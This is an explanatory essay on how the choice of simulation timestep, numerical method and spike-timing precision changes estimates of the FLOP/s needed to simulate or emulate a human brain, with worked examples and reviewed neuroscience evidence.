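# Simulation timestep and spike-timing precision in estimates of the brain's computing power

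## What a timestep is and how it multiplies the compute estimate

Researchers have long tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain, or to run a working software copy of one. A common method is to imagine simulating the brain piece by piece, and to multiply the number of pieces by the arithmetic each needs per update and by the number of updates per second. The timestep is the interval of simulated time between updates, usually stated in milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). A simulation with a 0.1 ms timestep performs ten times as many updates per simulated second as one with a 1 ms timestep, so two estimates that assume the same anatomy can still differ tenfold.

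### Neurons, spikes and FLOP/s

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. The end of the axon divides, and each ending meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that there are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

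Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and out, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about 1 ms. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At a synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell and shifts that cell's voltage. Modellers often summarise the size of this shift in a single number, the synaptic weight.

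A neuron's membrane voltage changes continuously, while its spikes are brief, separate events. Spikes are also rare, so most neurons do not fire during most milliseconds. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each neuron, partly because the brain's energy supply could not sustain much more.

These estimates usually measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, and FLOP/s means such operations per second. A mechanistic estimate counts the FLOP/s needed to run a model of the brain's own parts, in order to show that some amount of computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks suffice for a crossing but not how few a cleverer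 design could use. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, had a stricter aim, a one-to-one software model of a particular brain. The computing power needed to model the brain's own mechanisms is closer to the quantity that matters for that aim.

### The multiplication

In its simplest form the estimate is

computing power (FLOP/s) = number of elements × FLOPs per update × updates per second,

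where the number of updates per second is one divided by the timestep in seconds. The elements may be neurons, synapses, or compartments, the small pieces into which detailed models divide a neuron so that each piece can have its own voltage.

A simulation of 10¹¹ neurons with a 10 ms timestep updates each neuron 100 times per second. At 10 FLOPs per neuron per update, it needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating the same brain with a 1 ms timestep needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a 0.1 ms timestep needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

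Ten FLOPs is a plausible figure for a simple model. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which an integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs and emits a spike at a threshold, requires 5 to 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, depending on the variant. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which computes the opening and closing of ion channels and so the shape of each spike, requires 1,200. Carlsmith breaks the Hodgkin-Huxley figure down into 120 FLOPs for each 0.1 ms step, or about 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron. Because the 1,200 is a figure per millisecond, not per update, multiplying it by 10,000 steps per second would count the short step twice.

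The amount of computation an update takes also depends on the numerical method. Euler's method, the simplest, evaluates the model's equations once per step, while the standard Runge-Kutta method evaluates them four times but often allows a longer step. The right timestep therefore depends on both the model and the method used to solve it, and a timestep that suits one combination may be needlessly short or too long for another.

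FLOP/s estimates normally assume that the simulation runs as fast as the real brain. If it can run slower, a shorter timestep can lengthen the run instead of requiring more hardware. The 2018 paper *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST* describes this tradeoff on SpiNNaker, a machine that typically updates its model neurons once per millisecond of real time. If a model needs 0.1 ms steps for accuracy, SpiNNaker can still update once per millisecond but treat each update as 0.1 ms of simulated time, so the simulation runs ten times slower than real time.

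### Timestep, jitter and coding resolution

Choosing a simulation timestep to match how precisely neurons time their spikes confuses three different quantities.

The timestep is part of the calculation, while jitter and coding resolution describe the brain. Jitter is the spread in a neuron's spike times when an experimenter repeats the same input, so a small jitter means high spike-timing precision. Coding resolution is the coarsest time bin that still preserves the information spike times carry, or their effect on behaviour, and it depends on how the rest of the brain uses the spikes. If randomly shifting every spike in a circuit by a few milliseconds left the animal's sight, hearing and movement unchanged, the circuit's coding resolution would be no finer than a few milliseconds.

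The coding resolution depends partly on whether neurons use a rate code or a timing code, which neuroscientists have long disputed. In a rate code, only the number of spikes over some interval matters, while in a timing code their exact times matter too. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that the evidence for timing being essential was incomplete, though they saw many mechanisms that could be sensitive to it. Carlsmith guessed in 2020 that rates are enough in many contexts but not all.

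Jitter alone does not determine what timestep a simulation needs. A neuron may repeat its spikes to within a millisecond, but if the cells it feeds respond only to the number of spikes that arrive in a tenth of a second, that precision goes unused. A group of neurons can also be more precise than any one of them. If 100 neurons respond to the same event, each with an independent jitter of 5 ms, their average locates the event to within about 0.5 ms, because averaging reduces independent errors by the square root of the number of neurons. Jitter is also hard to measure. Carlsmith, drawing on the neuroscientist Romain Brette, points out that differences between trials may reflect changes in the state of the brain rather than noise, so some of what looks like jitter may carry information.

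The coding resolution doesn't determine the timestep either. Even if only spike counts over 100 ms matter, a simulation that computes each spike from its ion channels must follow a voltage that rises and falls within a millisecond, or it may get the counts wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly list spike timing and the numerical difficulty of modelling spikes as separate constraints on the timestep. The timestep can also be longer than the timing precision that a simulation delivers. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, 2007) describes a scheme in which the program stores the exact time of each spike alongside the step in which it falls. For a simple model whose equations have an exact solution, a program with 1 ms steps can calculate that a neuron crossed its threshold at 3.37 ms. The scheme requires that signals take longer than one step to pass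 between neurons, and it adds computation because the program must also update a neuron at every incoming spike.

Even if real neurons scatter their spikes by a millisecond, it doesn't follow that a simulation can tolerate errors of a millisecond, because numerical error affects spike times differently from biological scatter. A basic simulation moves every spike to the next tick of one shared clock, so with 1 ms steps, two neurons that should fire at 3.1 and 3.9 ms both fire at 4 ms. Independent jitter would not systematically line them up. Whether such errors matter depends on the simulated network, and only tests with different timesteps can settle it.

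### Time-driven, event-driven and hybrid simulation

The arithmetic so far assumes that the computer updates every element at every step. This is time-driven simulation, which Brette and colleagues call "clock-driven". At each step the program advances every neuron's state by one timestep, checks which neurons have crossed their threshold, passes their spikes on to the target cells and resets the neurons that fired. The procedure works for any neuron model and is easy to program. NEST is a widely used simulator of spiking networks, and its tutorial *Neural simulations* gives a default step of 0.1 ms, so 15 ms of simulated time takes 150 steps even if nothing happens in most of them.

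An event-driven simulation computes only when an event occurs, such as a spike arriving at a synapse. The program keeps a queue of upcoming events in time order, takes out the earliest, calculates the state of the affected neuron at that moment, and adds new events to the queue if the neuron fires. It has no timestep and does not round spike times. The method needs a formula that gives the neuron's state at any later moment directly. Some integrate-and-fire models have one, but Hodgkin-Huxley models do not. If a synapse acts on its target gradually, the target neuron may fire some time after its last input. The program then has to predict that spike, and any further input may bring it forward, postpone it or cancel it.

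Hybrid simulation uses a clock for the neurons and a queue for the synapses. *Anatomy of a Cortical Simulator* (Ananthanarayanan and Modha, 2007) describes a simulator, C2, that works this way. In a 2009 description quoted by Carlsmith, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues say that C2 updates every neuron at every step of, say, 1 ms, but does work at a synapse only when a spike arrives there.

For a brain-sized network with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a 1 ms step, Carlsmith counts 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ synapse updates per second if the clock drives the synapses too. Only 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second reach the synapses, so the hybrid scheme cuts synaptic computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, provided that a synapse has nothing to compute between spikes.

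That condition holds more often than one might expect. The effect of a spike on the receiving cell usually fades over some milliseconds, but a simulation doesn't always have to calculate that decay separately at every synapse. Brette and colleagues point out that if the effects add up and all decay by the same linear rule, one variable per neuron can track the combined effect of thousands of synapses. The shortcut fails for synapses that saturate and for those that use NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the receiving cell's voltage.

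### Which part of the cost grows

Brette and colleagues put the cost of the two main strategies into formulas, which Sandberg and Bostrom adopt. For each second of biological time the cost is of the order of

time-driven: cU·N/dt + cP·F·N·p

event-driven: (cU + cS + cQ)·F·N·p

Here N is the number of neurons, F their average firing rate, p the number of synapses per neuron and dt the timestep. The other symbols are amounts of computation: cU for updating a neuron's state once, cP for passing one spike through one synapse, cS for calculating when a neuron will next fire, and cQ for adding an event to the queue and removing it. The time-driven formula includes synaptic computation only when spikes arrive, so it also describes a hybrid like C2.

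Let N = 10¹¹, F = 1 Hz (one spike per second), p = 10⁴ and dt = 0.1 ms. Each second there are N/dt = 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10¹⁵ neuron updates and F·N·p = 1 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁵ synaptic events. The timestep affects only the number of neuron updates. The table shows the effect of changing it, with the total calculated using 10 FLOPs per neuron update and 1 FLOP per synaptic event, the low end of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100.

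| Timestep | Neuron updates per second | Synaptic events per second | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 ms | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.1 ms | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.01 ms | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Shortening the timestep from 10 ms to 1 ms less than doubles the total compute, because synaptic events account for most of it at 10 ms. Going from 0.1 ms to 0.01 ms multiplies the total by about nine. Neuron updates and synaptic events contribute equally when dt = cU/(cP·F·p), which is 1 ms with these FLOP counts. A tenfold shorter step takes about ten times as much compute only when the step is well below that value. At 100 FLOPs per synaptic event, the value falls to 0.01 ms, so choosing between 1 ms and 0.1 ms hardly affects the total. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons at 120 FLOPs per update and synapses back at 1 FLOP per event, it rises to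 12 ms, and any step short enough to run such a model is in the range where compute is almost inversely proportional to step length.

If every synapse needs its own update at every step, however, the number of synapse updates rises in proportion to the number of steps. For the example's 10¹⁵ synapses, a 0.1 ms step would mean 10¹⁹ synapse updates per second, compared with 10¹⁵ events per second.

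Event-driven simulation has no fixed timestep, but it doesn't obviously need less computation. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets an input every 0.1 ms on average. An event-driven program must update the neuron at each input, about as often as a time-driven program with a 0.1 ms step would. At 10 FLOPs per update, this requires 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain, not counting the computation needed to manage the event queue or predict spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the two methods would be about equally fast. Event-driven simulation would have more of an advantage at lower firing rates. At 0.1 Hz, there would be a tenth as many events, but a time-driven program would still update each neuron at every step.

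Counting FLOPs also leaves out much of what slows real simulators down. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* that NEST, simulating networks of simple model neurons, spends most of its running time delivering spikes rather than updating neurons, largely because the processor has to wait for data from scattered places in memory. A shorter timestep should therefore lengthen a run on such a machine by less than the FLOP count implies. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming enough memory and communication to keep the arithmetic units busy.

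## Recordings: how precisely neurons time their spikes

Neuroscientists study spike timing by repeating an input and measuring how much the spike times vary, by blurring recorded spike times and measuring how much information is lost, or by changing the spike times and checking for an effect. Published figures for timing precision range from about 0.2 milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. Much of that spread comes from differences in the neuron's input and in what the experimenter measured.

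### Repeating the same input

The best-known measurement comes from *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (Mainen and Sejnowski, 1995). Mainen and Sejnowski used drugs to silence the synapses in slices of rat cortex, injected current directly into one neuron at a time, and repeated each current about 25 times. When they held the current constant for 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike varied across trials with a standard deviation of only 0.62 ms. By the last spike, the standard deviation had grown to 31 ms because small variations in the intervals between spikes added up. The number of spikes varied by only about 10%.

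They then added rapid random fluctuations to the current, to imitate the input a neuron gets from its many synapses. Timing now stayed precise throughout the trial. In the most reliable set of trials from each of ten cells, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation below 1 ms. Slower fluctuations reduced the precision, but it stayed between 1 and 2 ms for most responses.

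A simple threshold model explains why the same cell can look precise or sloppy. Electrical noise shifts the moment of threshold crossing by roughly

jitter ≈ size of the noise ÷ speed at which the voltage is rising.

With 0.2 mV of noise, a voltage that rises by 0.5 mV per millisecond crosses the spike threshold within about 0.4 ms of its usual time. If the voltage rises by only 0.01 mV per millisecond, the same noise shifts the spike by 20 ms. Because the stimulus affects how fast the voltage rises, a jitter figure means little without a description of the stimulus.

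The figure of under 1 ms is also close to a best case. It leaves out spikes that fell outside the clusters, and occasionally a spike disappeared or shifted by tens of milliseconds. *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics*, which used the same kind of experiment, reports that spike times stayed stable over a wide range of fluctuation strengths, but that at certain strengths a tiny change in the input shifted them a lot. Mainen and Sejnowski also silenced the synapses, so their experiment tested only the last step, the conversion of current into spikes. They say that unreliable synapses could reduce the precision they found.

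Recordings from intact brains show some of that loss of precision. *Synaptic Basis for the Generation of Response Variation in Auditory Cortex* describes a neuron recorded while the same tone was played ten times. Its input had a jitter of 0.32 ms, but its spikes had a jitter of 1.93 ms, so most of the spread arose while the cell was summing its inputs. Another 13 neurons showed the same pattern. Bair and Koch (1996) analysed recordings from awake monkeys in area MT, a motion-sensitive part of visual cortex. When the animals watched dots moving unpredictably, the neurons' firing rose and fell at times that repeated to within a few milliseconds. When the whole pattern moved rigidly, these repeatable changes in firing disappeared, much as precision did under constant current in the slices.

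The range of 0.4 to 1.4 ms that Sandberg and Bostrom cite in their roadmap comes from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Some groups of spikes recurred there with nearly identical spacing more often than seemed likely by chance. The excess was clearest when the analysis treated two patterns as the same if their spikes matched to within 0.4 to 1.4 ms. These repeats appeared even without a stimulus. The range therefore describes how exactly a pattern recurs, but doesn't directly measure how closely spikes follow an input.

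It also depends on how many precise patterns would occur by chance. Oram, Wiener and colleagues (1999), in *Stochastic nature of precisely timed spike patterns in visual system neuronal responses*, looked for groups of three and four spikes with 1 ms precision in the thalamus and primary visual cortex of monkeys. They found many, but the patterns carried no information beyond the spike count, and a random model that matched the neurons' coarser statistics produced similar numbers. The 0.4–1.4 ms range is weak evidence for a code at that resolution.

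### Blurring the spike times

Researchers test whether fine timing carries information by sorting the same spikes into wider and wider time bins and calculating how much is lost.

Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, did this for H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. They took the flies outdoors and turned them on a motor along paths modelled on real flight. They then cut the spike record into windows of 25 ms, roughly the time in which visual motion affects the fly's behaviour, and divided each window into bins. With 1 ms bins a window becomes a string of 25 ones and zeros, and with a single 25 ms bin only the spike count remains. The information in the strings is

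information = total variety of strings − variety that remains when the stimulus repeats.

Both terms are entropies, measured in bits. One extra bit lets an observer tell apart twice as many equally likely stimuli. To estimate the second term, the experimenters replayed a five-second stretch of motion 100 times.

The information rate doubled as the bins shrank from 25 ms to below 1 ms. Shrinking them from 2 ms to a fraction of a millisecond added nearly 30%, or almost one bit per behaviourally relevant window. The added information was about the motion. Pairs of spikes that looked identical in 2 ms bins came after distinguishably different movements when their spacing differed by a fraction of a millisecond.

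The stimulus was too slow to explain this precision. The motion changed over about 55 ms, and 99.9% of its power lay below 30 cycles per second. Three successive spikes after a reversal of direction still had jitters of only 0.72, 0.81 and 1.22 ms, and the interval between the first two varied by just 0.21 ms. Spikes can therefore be timed more precisely relative to each other than to the stimulus, because part of the jitter shifts them together.

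Some of this jitter was the neuron's response to light that the experimenters had not held constant, rather than noise. Passing clouds changed the brightness slightly from one trial to the next, and brighter light made some spikes come earlier, with correlations as strong as −0.42. Uncontrolled inputs are likely to be a much larger problem in cortex, where a neuron also receives input from thousands of other cells.

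Firing rate also matters in this neuron. Spavieri, Eichner and Borst (2010), in *Coding Efficiency of Fly Motion Processing Is Set by Firing Rate*, recorded from H1 at many combinations of temperature and brightness. Temperature changed the average firing rate but not the precision of spike timing, and the amount of information depended mainly on the rate. This is compatible with spike timing also mattering, because a neuron that fires more often has more spikes to convey information, and the timing of each one can still carry part of the message.

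In mammals, precision seems to follow the speed of the stimulus more closely. Butts and colleagues (2007) recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus of cats, the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eye to the cortex. They compared a uniformly flickering screen, which changed brightness at random 120 times a second, with a film from a camera on the head of a roaming cat. Total jitter was 2.3 times larger for the film in one class of cell and 3.8 times larger in another. Under flicker, a typical neuron's responses lasted about a third as long as the stimulus features that triggered them. The neurons' precision thus changed with the stimulus, staying a few times finer than the features they represented.

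Experiments with laboratory flicker can therefore suggest that the visual system needs more precise spike timing than ordinary vision requires. For natural scenes, a resolution of around 10 ms may preserve much of the important information in the relative timing of these cells' spikes. The fly's H1 neuron does not fit the same ratio, because its spike timing was many times finer than the timescale on which the motion changed. But H1 is one of a small group of neurons that help to stabilise flight, and there is no strong reason to expect a typical cortical neuron to be as precise.

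All these calculations are weakened by using a computer program to read the code. The program is given the time the stimulus began and can compare hundreds of trials, while a cell in the fly's brain has only the spikes that reach it. Information that an experimenter can extract may play no part in what the brain does next. *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) gives the example of blood oxygen, whose level in visual cortex varies with the orientation of a bar that the animal sees. An observer could read the orientation from the oxygen level, but nobody concludes that the brain computes with oxygen levels. The same objection applies to firing rates.

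### Changing the timing

Stimulating neurons directly avoids this problem. In *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, Yang, DeWeese, Otazu and colleagues (2008) implanted pairs of electrodes in the auditory cortex of rats and stimulated the neurons there. The rats could use timing differences as short as 3 ms to guide their choices, so something downstream of auditory cortex can detect differences that small. It is less clear whether it normally does so, because an electrical pulse drives many neurons at once, producing a stronger and more synchronous signal than most natural activity. Hearing also depends on timing more than most senses do.

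The most complete chain of evidence comes from the breathing muscles of the Bengalese finch, a songbird. Srivastava, Holmes and colleagues (2016), in *Motor control by precisely timed spike patterns*, chose to study breathing partly because it is slow. One breath takes 400 to 1,000 ms, so it has no obvious need for millisecond control.

The researchers first recorded from single motor units, each consisting of one motor neuron and the muscle fibres it drives. One interval between spikes partly predicted the next. When the researchers added jitter to the spike times, this relationship came close to its full strength only if the jitter was about 1 ms or less. In seven of eight birds, spike timing also carried significant information about the air pressure that followed, roughly as much as the firing rate did.

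Next they compared groups of three spikes that spanned 20 ms and differed only in whether the middle spike came 10 or 12 ms after the first. The two patterns were followed by different air pressures. To check that timing was the cause, they applied the same patterns as electrical pulses, first to muscle fibres in a dish, where the force changed, and then to the muscles of six anaesthetised birds, where the air pressure changed. When they moved the middle pulse from 2 to 18 ms after the first in steps of 2 ms, every pair of patterns produced significantly different pressures.

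A natural 2 ms shift had a real but small effect. When the effect was clearest, the average pressures after the two patterns differed by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the bird with the most data. Someone guessing from a single pressure reading at that moment which pattern had come before would be right about 52% of the time. This was the effect of only one motor unit, however, and it could be larger if several of the many units in the muscle shifted together.

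The cause lies in the muscle, where two spikes less than about 20 ms apart produce more force than the sum of their separate effects. The boost grows as the spikes get closer together. Sober and colleagues (2018) review similar evidence from moths, fruit flies, songbirds and humans, and note that shortening a single interval to 5–10 ms can sharply increase peak force even if the number of spikes stays the same. In hawk moths, spike timing in all ten flight muscles is precise to between 0.8 and 2.0 ms on average, according to *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* (2023).

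Some of this precision is also present in the brain. In *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area*, Tang and colleagues (2014) recorded from RA, a songbird brain area that plays a role like motor cortex in mammals. Its spike timing carried much more information about the coming sound than its firing rate did. *Millisecond-scale motor coding precedes sensorimotor learning in songbirds* reports that the millisecond code is present even in young birds that have yet to learn their song through practice. Birdsong uses some of the fastest muscles known in vertebrates, so RA may be more like a specialized neuron such as H1 than like the areas of human cortex that handle language or planning.

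### Timing and learning at synapses

Spike timing might matter for learning even where it doesn't affect immediate behaviour. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse becomes stronger or weaker depending on which of its two neurons fires first. Markram and colleagues showed this in 1997 with pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat cortex. The synapse grew stronger when the receiving neuron fired 10 ms after the sending neuron, and weaker when it fired 10 ms before. A gap of 100 ms had no effect. Bi and Poo (1998) measured the effect of spike timing in cultured neurons from the rat hippocampus and found that synapses changed when the two spikes fell within about 20 ms of each other.

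A timing error of 1 ms can turn strengthening into weakening, or vice versa, near the centre of the window in which a pair of spikes changes a synapse's strength, because the error can reverse the order of the spikes. The same error hardly matters near the window's edges. A simulation that rounds both spikes to the same timestep loses their order.

It is doubtful how far this rule governs learning in a living brain. The classic experiments repeated one artificial pairing dozens of times, whereas neurons in a living brain fire irregularly and receive many inputs at once. The change in the synapse also depends on how fast the cells are firing, the voltage in the dendrites and the amount of calcium around the cells. Slices are often kept in more calcium than the brain normally contains, and at more natural levels the timing rule can change shape or vanish. Synapses can also strengthen without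 any spike in the receiving cell. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a reason to preserve the order of spikes that occur close together in time, but it would be a mistake to treat one curve measured in slices as the learning rule of the whole brain.

### The case for a rate code

A cortical neuron rarely responds the same way twice to the same picture. Both the number and the timing of its spikes change, often about as much as they would if the neuron fired at random around some average rate. Neuroscientists have traditionally concluded that the cortex uses a rate code, which it reads by averaging over many neurons or over time.

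London, Roth and colleagues (2010) gave this argument a firmer basis in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*. They recorded from the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, in living rats. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the cells it contacts. If the neuron contacts 1,500 cells, each has only about a 2% chance of firing an extra spike. But the added spikes can trigger others, so a single extra spike may soon change the detailed pattern of activity around it.

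London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of any stimulus. The threshold formula roughly implies that, with 3 mV of noise, the voltage would have to climb at about 3 mV per millisecond to keep the jitter near 1 ms. Only a large, sudden input could raise it that fast, such as the volleys proposed in the theory of synfire chains, in which each group of neurons fires together and sets off the next. London and colleagues looked for such events, found very few, and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates.

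The same area does produce fast, well-timed activity under other conditions. When mice actively touch an object with a whisker, excitatory neurons in layer 4, a main entry point for signals from the thalamus, fire over 70% of their spikes within millisecond-scale periods after contact. Their responses also vary less than random firing would. How often the sudden inputs occur may depend on the layer and on what the animal is doing.

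Brette argues that variability between trials does not show that neurons code information in firing rates, because attention, recent experience and ongoing activity also differ from trial to trial. In both visual and auditory cortex, the activity of neighbouring neurons accounts for a large part of the variation, which would be impossible if each cell's noise were independent. He also points out that most timing theories concern when a neuron spikes relative to other neurons. If a whole group fires 5 ms late on one trial, every cell's timing shifts relative to the stimulus, but the pattern within the group stays the same. A single cell can also be both highly precise and highly variable, as Reich, Victor and colleagues (1997) observed in the visual system.

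This reply works well against the traditional argument, since variability alone cannot show that timing is irrelevant. It works less well against London and colleagues, because the noise they describe arises inside the network and carries no information about the animal's state or anything else. Brette allows for chaos, in which small disturbances grow but the variables keep certain relations to one another. Cortical neurons might likewise preserve some relative timing while their absolute spike times drift. Recording one neuron at a time cannot show whether they do. The experiments on mammalian cortex described here all used rats, mice, cats or monkeys, so any figure for human cortex is an extrapolation.

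A simulation could need fine time resolution even if neurons used a pure rate code. Malyshev and colleagues (2013) injected small artificial synaptic currents, buried in fluctuating noise, into neurons in slices of rat visual cortex. The population's firing rate changed within 2 to 2.5 ms. Part of the rise came from new spikes, and part came from existing spikes that shifted into the peak, which left a dip after it but didn't change the total number of spikes. If downstream cells respond to such rapid changes, a model that ignores the exact timing of individual spikes would still have to track the population's rate at a resolution of about 2 ms.

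## Simulation tests: how small the timestep must be

A simulated neuron can miss its correct spike time by more than a real neuron's jitter even if its equations are perfect, because the computer only approximates their solution. Errors arise when the program simulates the fast ion channels that produce a spike and when it calculates when the spike occurred.

### Fast ion channels

In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a spike begins when gates in the sodium channels open. *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, a paper on real-time simulation of ion channels, gives these gates a time constant of less than 0.5 ms. This is the time the fraction of open gates takes to move about 63% of the way to its new steady value, and a simulator's timestep must be short enough to follow that change.

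Suppose the gate's time constant is 0.4 ms. At each step, Euler's method moves the gate a fraction of the remaining distance to its target, equal to the timestep divided by the time constant. With a 0.1 ms step the gate covers 25% of the distance, close to the correct 22%. With a 1 ms step it covers 250%, so it overshoots and ends up one and a half times as far from the target on the other side. The next step takes it even further away, and the simulation fails.

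The required timestep varies from model to model. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* tests a Hodgkin-Huxley-type neuron from the striatum, a region deep in the brain, using a second-order Runge-Kutta method. The spike was wrong at 0.05 ms and began to take the right shape at 0.03 ms. The paper's simulations used 0.005 ms. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) accepted 0.1 ms for the Hodgkin-Huxley model and thought that another model that reproduces the full shape of the spike could use a timestep of up to 0.25 ms.

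A better numerical method can allow longer timesteps. Exponential methods calculate the gate's decay towards its target with the exact formula for a fixed target, so a long step cannot overshoot. Tian and Zhou (2020) built on this idea in *Exponential Time Differencing Algorithm for Pulse-Coupled Hodgkin-Huxley Neural Networks*. Their method is adaptive because the equations are much harder to solve during a spike than between spikes. It took steps about ten times longer than those of a standard second-order method and still traced the voltage accurately.

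### One neuron worked through

An integrate-and-fire neuron has no fast channels, so it isolates the problem of placing the spike. Take a neuron with a time constant of 20 ms, a steady drive that pulls its voltage towards 20 mV, a threshold of 15 mV and a starting voltage of 0. Its equation and exact solution are

dV/dt = (20 − V)/20

V(t) = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

The voltage reaches 15 mV when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, so the neuron spikes at 20·ln 4 = 27.726 ms. The table compares this time with the one a simulator would produce.

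| Method | Timestep | Reported spike | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 ms | 28.0 ms | +0.274 ms |
| Euler | 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | −0.026 ms |
| Exact exponential update, spike on the grid | 1 ms | 28.0 ms | +0.274 ms |
| Exact exponential update, crossing interpolated | 1 ms | 27.731 ms | +0.005 ms |

The last method calculates a voltage of 14.815 mV at 27 ms and 15.068 mV at 28 ms. It then draws a straight line between the two points, which crosses 15 mV 73% of the way along. Its error is about a fifth of the 0.1 ms Euler run's, and it uses a tenth as many updates.

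Both improvements are necessary. The exact update alone still gives 28.0 ms, because the program checks the voltage only once per millisecond. Interpolation alone makes the 1 ms Euler result worse. Euler's method uses the slope at the start of each step, where the voltage is rising fastest, so the simulated voltage is too high. After 27 steps it is 14.993 mV, and interpolation would put the spike at 27.03 ms, 0.7 ms early. Without interpolation, the spike time is rounded up to the next tick, which happens to offset most of that error.

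Small errors also add up. If the neuron resets to zero after each spike and the drive continues, 1 ms Euler steps produce a spike every 28 ms instead of every 27.726 ms. The firing rate is only 1% too low, which would hardly matter for a rate code, but the 36th spike arrives at 1,008 ms instead of 998 ms.

### Spikes on a grid in a network

In a network, these errors also affect how neurons influence each other. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998) found in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks* that standard Euler and second-order Runge-Kutta methods need very small steps to reproduce how large networks synchronise. When the shared clock lines up spikes, the cells they reach also receive their inputs together. Hansel and colleagues proposed interpolating the spike times, as in the worked example, and correcting the voltage after each reset to match the interpolated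 time.

Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, measured how much interpolating spike times improves accuracy. They simulated a ring of 128 neurons for one second, during which each neuron fired about 11 times, and compared the final voltages with those from a run with very small timesteps. Without interpolation, second-order and fourth-order Runge-Kutta methods were no more accurate than a first-order one, because every reset introduced an error proportional to the timestep. A first-order method would need steps of 10⁻⁶ ms for six-digit accuracy. With interpolation, a second-order method reached that accuracy with steps of 0.01 ms, and a fourth-order method could use steps of 0.5 ms.

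Six digits is far more accuracy than any brain model can use. If errors keep scaling with step size at the same rates, three digits would require steps of about 0.001 ms with a first-order method and 0.3 ms with the interpolated second-order scheme. The 0.5 ms result depends on synapses whose effect begins very smoothly. With a more common synapse model, whose effect rises linearly at first, the fourth-order scheme was only second-order accurate. Shelley and Tao's network also had no inhibition, and its neurons all received the same slow drive, so it was an easier case than cortex.

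In *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) examined when it is worthwhile to keep spike times between grid points. Their program stores an exact time with each spike, as in the scheme Brette and colleagues describe. They first tested a single integrate-and-fire neuron receiving 16,000 random input spikes per second. When spikes had to fall on the grid, the timing error shrank only in proportion to the step. With cubic interpolation, halving the step cut the error about sixteenfold. Using the exact arrival times of incoming spikes brought no real benefit if the neuron's own spikes were still restricted to the grid.

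They then timed a network of 12,800 neurons and 15.6 million synapses. At the same timestep, the grid method was faster because it did less work for each incoming spike. But the off-grid method could reach a given accuracy with a longer timestep. It finished sooner when the spike-time error had to be below 0.023 ms, while the grid method finished sooner when larger errors were acceptable.

That crossover is about a tenth of the smallest variation in the recordings, the 0.21 ms spread in the interval between two spikes of the fly's H1 neuron. In a network like this one, a plain grid with a fairly short step may therefore reach biological spike-timing precision with less computation than interpolation. Interpolation is more valuable where restricting spikes to the grid would distort synchrony, or where short steps require too much computation for other reasons.

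### Whether cheap neuron models stay cheap

The trade-off between method and step also affects the most widely used estimates of the computation needed to simulate a neuron, Izhikevich's counts of FLOPs per simulated millisecond. His own model, which represents a neuron with two variables and resets them after each spike, takes 13 FLOPs with Euler's method. His figure for the Hodgkin-Huxley model is 1,200, or 120 per 0.1 ms step, which assumes that calculating an exponential takes only ten operations.

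The 92-fold difference combines a factor of about nine from the computation per update and a factor of ten from the timestep. Izhikevich chose each model's timestep to give "a reasonable numerical accuracy", but did not apply the same error standard to every model. Models that trace the whole spike needed short steps, while he used a full millisecond for his own model, which cuts the spike off at its peak and resets.

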